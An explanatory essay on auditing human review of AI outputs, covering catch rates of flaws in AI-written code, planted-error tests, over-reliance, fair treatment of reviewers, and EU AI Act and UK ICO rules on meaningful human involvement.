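The shop's capacity for oversight has quadrupled if measured by the number of reviews, grown by half if measured by the number of changes people understand, and grown by a third if measured by the number of flaws they catch. Yet the chance that a reviewer catches any given flaw has fallen by two thirds, and eight times as many flaws get through.

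All these figures are correct. Totals can rise with the volume of work even while people review each item less well. A total is useful for judging how much the team gets from its reviewers' time, but the catch rate is more useful to a customer who depends on one particular change. The shop's losses depend on the flaws that get through and how much damage each one does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is the most useful standard here.

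By that standard, the shop also has to ask what would have happened to the other 1,500 changes without AI help. If nobody would have written them, or they would have waited for a careful review, AI help has let through 70 more flaws a week. But if they would have gone live unreviewed, they would have contained 75 flaws. The old process would then have let through 85 flaws a week, compared with 80 under the new one, so AI help has brought a slight improvement.

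The shop could also go back to reviewing 500 changes carefully, chosen by risk. At a catch rate of 60%, the developers would catch more than 20 of the 100 flaws if the chosen changes contained at least 34 of them. A random 500 would contain about 25, so the sorting only has to be moderately better than chance. The other 1,500 changes would get no human review, which is reasonable only if mistakes in them would do little harm. To review all 2,000 and let through only ten flaws, the developers would need a catch rate of 90%.

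The audit's estimates are also uncertain. If the 30% comes from questions about 100 randomly chosen changes, the number understood could be from about 420 to 780 a week. The shop can be confident that the share has fallen far below 80%, but much less confident about how far the total has risen.

### When the measures disagree

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signs of trouble. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. These three conditions can help explain why a reviewer does well on one measure and badly on another.

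Suppose the developer explains the reference number correctly but approves a version that creates it inside the retry loop. She can interpret the information, so perhaps she didn't notice the line in the three minutes she had, or the review page had collapsed that file. If she finds the flaw when a colleague shows her the whole file again, she needs fewer changes to review each day or a better display. Alternatively, she may have taken her explanation from the summary, which a follow-up question could reveal.

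A reviewer can also catch most planted errors but explain them badly. Frequent false alarms, hints from the assistant or familiar errors could each account for that. If none does, she may recognise bad code from experience without being able to say what is wrong with it. Removing her from payment code for her poor explanations would be a mistake. But her skill may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of flaws, so the next planted errors should include some.

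If a reviewer does well with the assistant and badly without it, her catch rate on flaws the assistant misses will help show whether she is checking its work or deferring to it. If she does better without the assistant, the team could try hiding the summary until she has recorded a first verdict.

A high rate of agreement with an AI is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS report. Planting errors in the recommendations, or having officers record their own verdicts before seeing the system's, could show whether they were judging the cases themselves.

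### Gaming the audit

Any of these measures becomes less informative if reviewers learn to score well on it without reviewing better. They may tell each other about the planted errors or have an AI answer the comprehension questions, so the team needs to keep planting new errors and should ask some of the questions in person.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that reviewers record a reason when they agree with the AI, as well as when they disagree. This could help on a few important changes, but if reviewers have to do it forty times a day, many will probably paste in the assistant's summary.

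Performance targets can make human review less thorough. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used automated income matching to demand money back from people on welfare. Employees were supposed to review the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS report attributes this partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

A target for rejections would cause the opposite problem. If the shop required its developers to reject 10% of changes, they would have to reject 200 a week. Only 100 changes a week are flawed, so even perfect reviewers would have to reject 100 sound ones. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as one possible performance indicator, which managers could easily turn into such a target.

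The audit also takes time from ordinary reviews. If developers have to answer questions and still review forty changes a day, they will hurry through the reviews, and the audit will lower the catch rate it is supposed to measure. Their daily quota should fall by enough to cover the extra work.

### Testing staff fairly

Planting errors involves some deception, because reviewers must not know which items are planted. They may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, or start to distrust their colleagues' work. The case for doing it anyway is that bad reviews harm customers, and auditors can't measure how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work if the reviewers know where the errors are.

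The team can be open about everything else. Before the audit starts, it should tell reviewers that some changes will contain planted errors, roughly how many, who will see the results and what the shop will do with them. Afterwards, it should show each developer the errors she missed.

Punishing individuals on the basis of this audit would be unfair. With 60 planted errors and ten developers, each developer sees only about six, far too few to judge her by. The combined scores are good enough to judge the process, and the EDPS report likewise recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the whole system instead of blaming the operator. If most of the team misses the same error, the likely causes include the three-minute reviews and the assistant's misleading summary.

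Attaching pay to the scores could even create a legal problem for the shop. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a factory worker whose pay an algorithm sets from performance data, with nobody reviewing the result. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making with a significant effect on a person, which is subject to legal safeguards. A program that cut a developer's bonus because of her catch rate would be very similar.

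### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products under Annex I. An amending law set these later dates in July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The shop's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, but an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants could run the same kind of audit.

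Providers of high-risk systems have to design them so that the people overseeing them can do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* lists in full. The organisation that uses the system has its own duty under Article 26 to choose overseers who are competent, trained and have enough authority, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to test whether a reviewer understood a particular output. The audit can still provide evidence about most of the five abilities:

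| What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence from the audit | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Predictions of its mistakes; catch rate | Whether she would notice a new kind of failure |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on AI too much | How often she accepts wrong recommendations | Whether she is aware of the tendency (people can know about it and still defer) |
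| Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension questions | Whether she interprets other outputs correctly |
| Disregard or override the output | Rejected planted errors; overrides in the log | Whether she would override it under pressure from a manager |
| Stop the system safely | None | Whether the stop button works and she knows when to use it |

The shop would need to run a drill to test the stop button. To find out whether reviewers feel free to say no, it could interview them and look at what happened to people who delayed a release. In a non-binding guideline, AESIA recommends using its forced-error mode to address over-reliance and assessing people after training.

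In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation has to provide safeguards, including a way to have a human review it. Rejecting a job application can be a decision of this kind, but most code changes aren't, because they aren't decisions about a person.

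Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person is meaningfully involved if she does the following:

- reviews the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome
- can influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change the decision
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- considers the relevant information about the case

The guidance also advises organisations to record how the person was involved. It is still a draft, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions among the regulator's future work.

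The measures in the audit could provide evidence of whether reviewers were trained and considered the relevant information. They can't show whether reviewers have authority, which depends on what happens when someone tries to change a decision. The ICO expects a person to meet these criteria in every decision, and doesn't accept occasional spot checks as a substitute. An audit can sample reviews to assess their quality, but it can't replace a real review of every case.

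An audit can't rely only on organisations' own accounts of their reviews. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. But when the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making some of the decisions alone. In one case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager looks closely at the green applicants but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicks the button, the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

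An audit that averaged over all applicants could miss this, because the manager might explain every green candidate's application very well. Auditors should therefore sample the AI's accept and reject recommendations separately. If reviewers can't answer basic questions about the red applicants, the employer has evidence that its human review may not count as meaningful. It then has to give those applicants a proper review or treat the rejections as automated and apply the legal safeguards.
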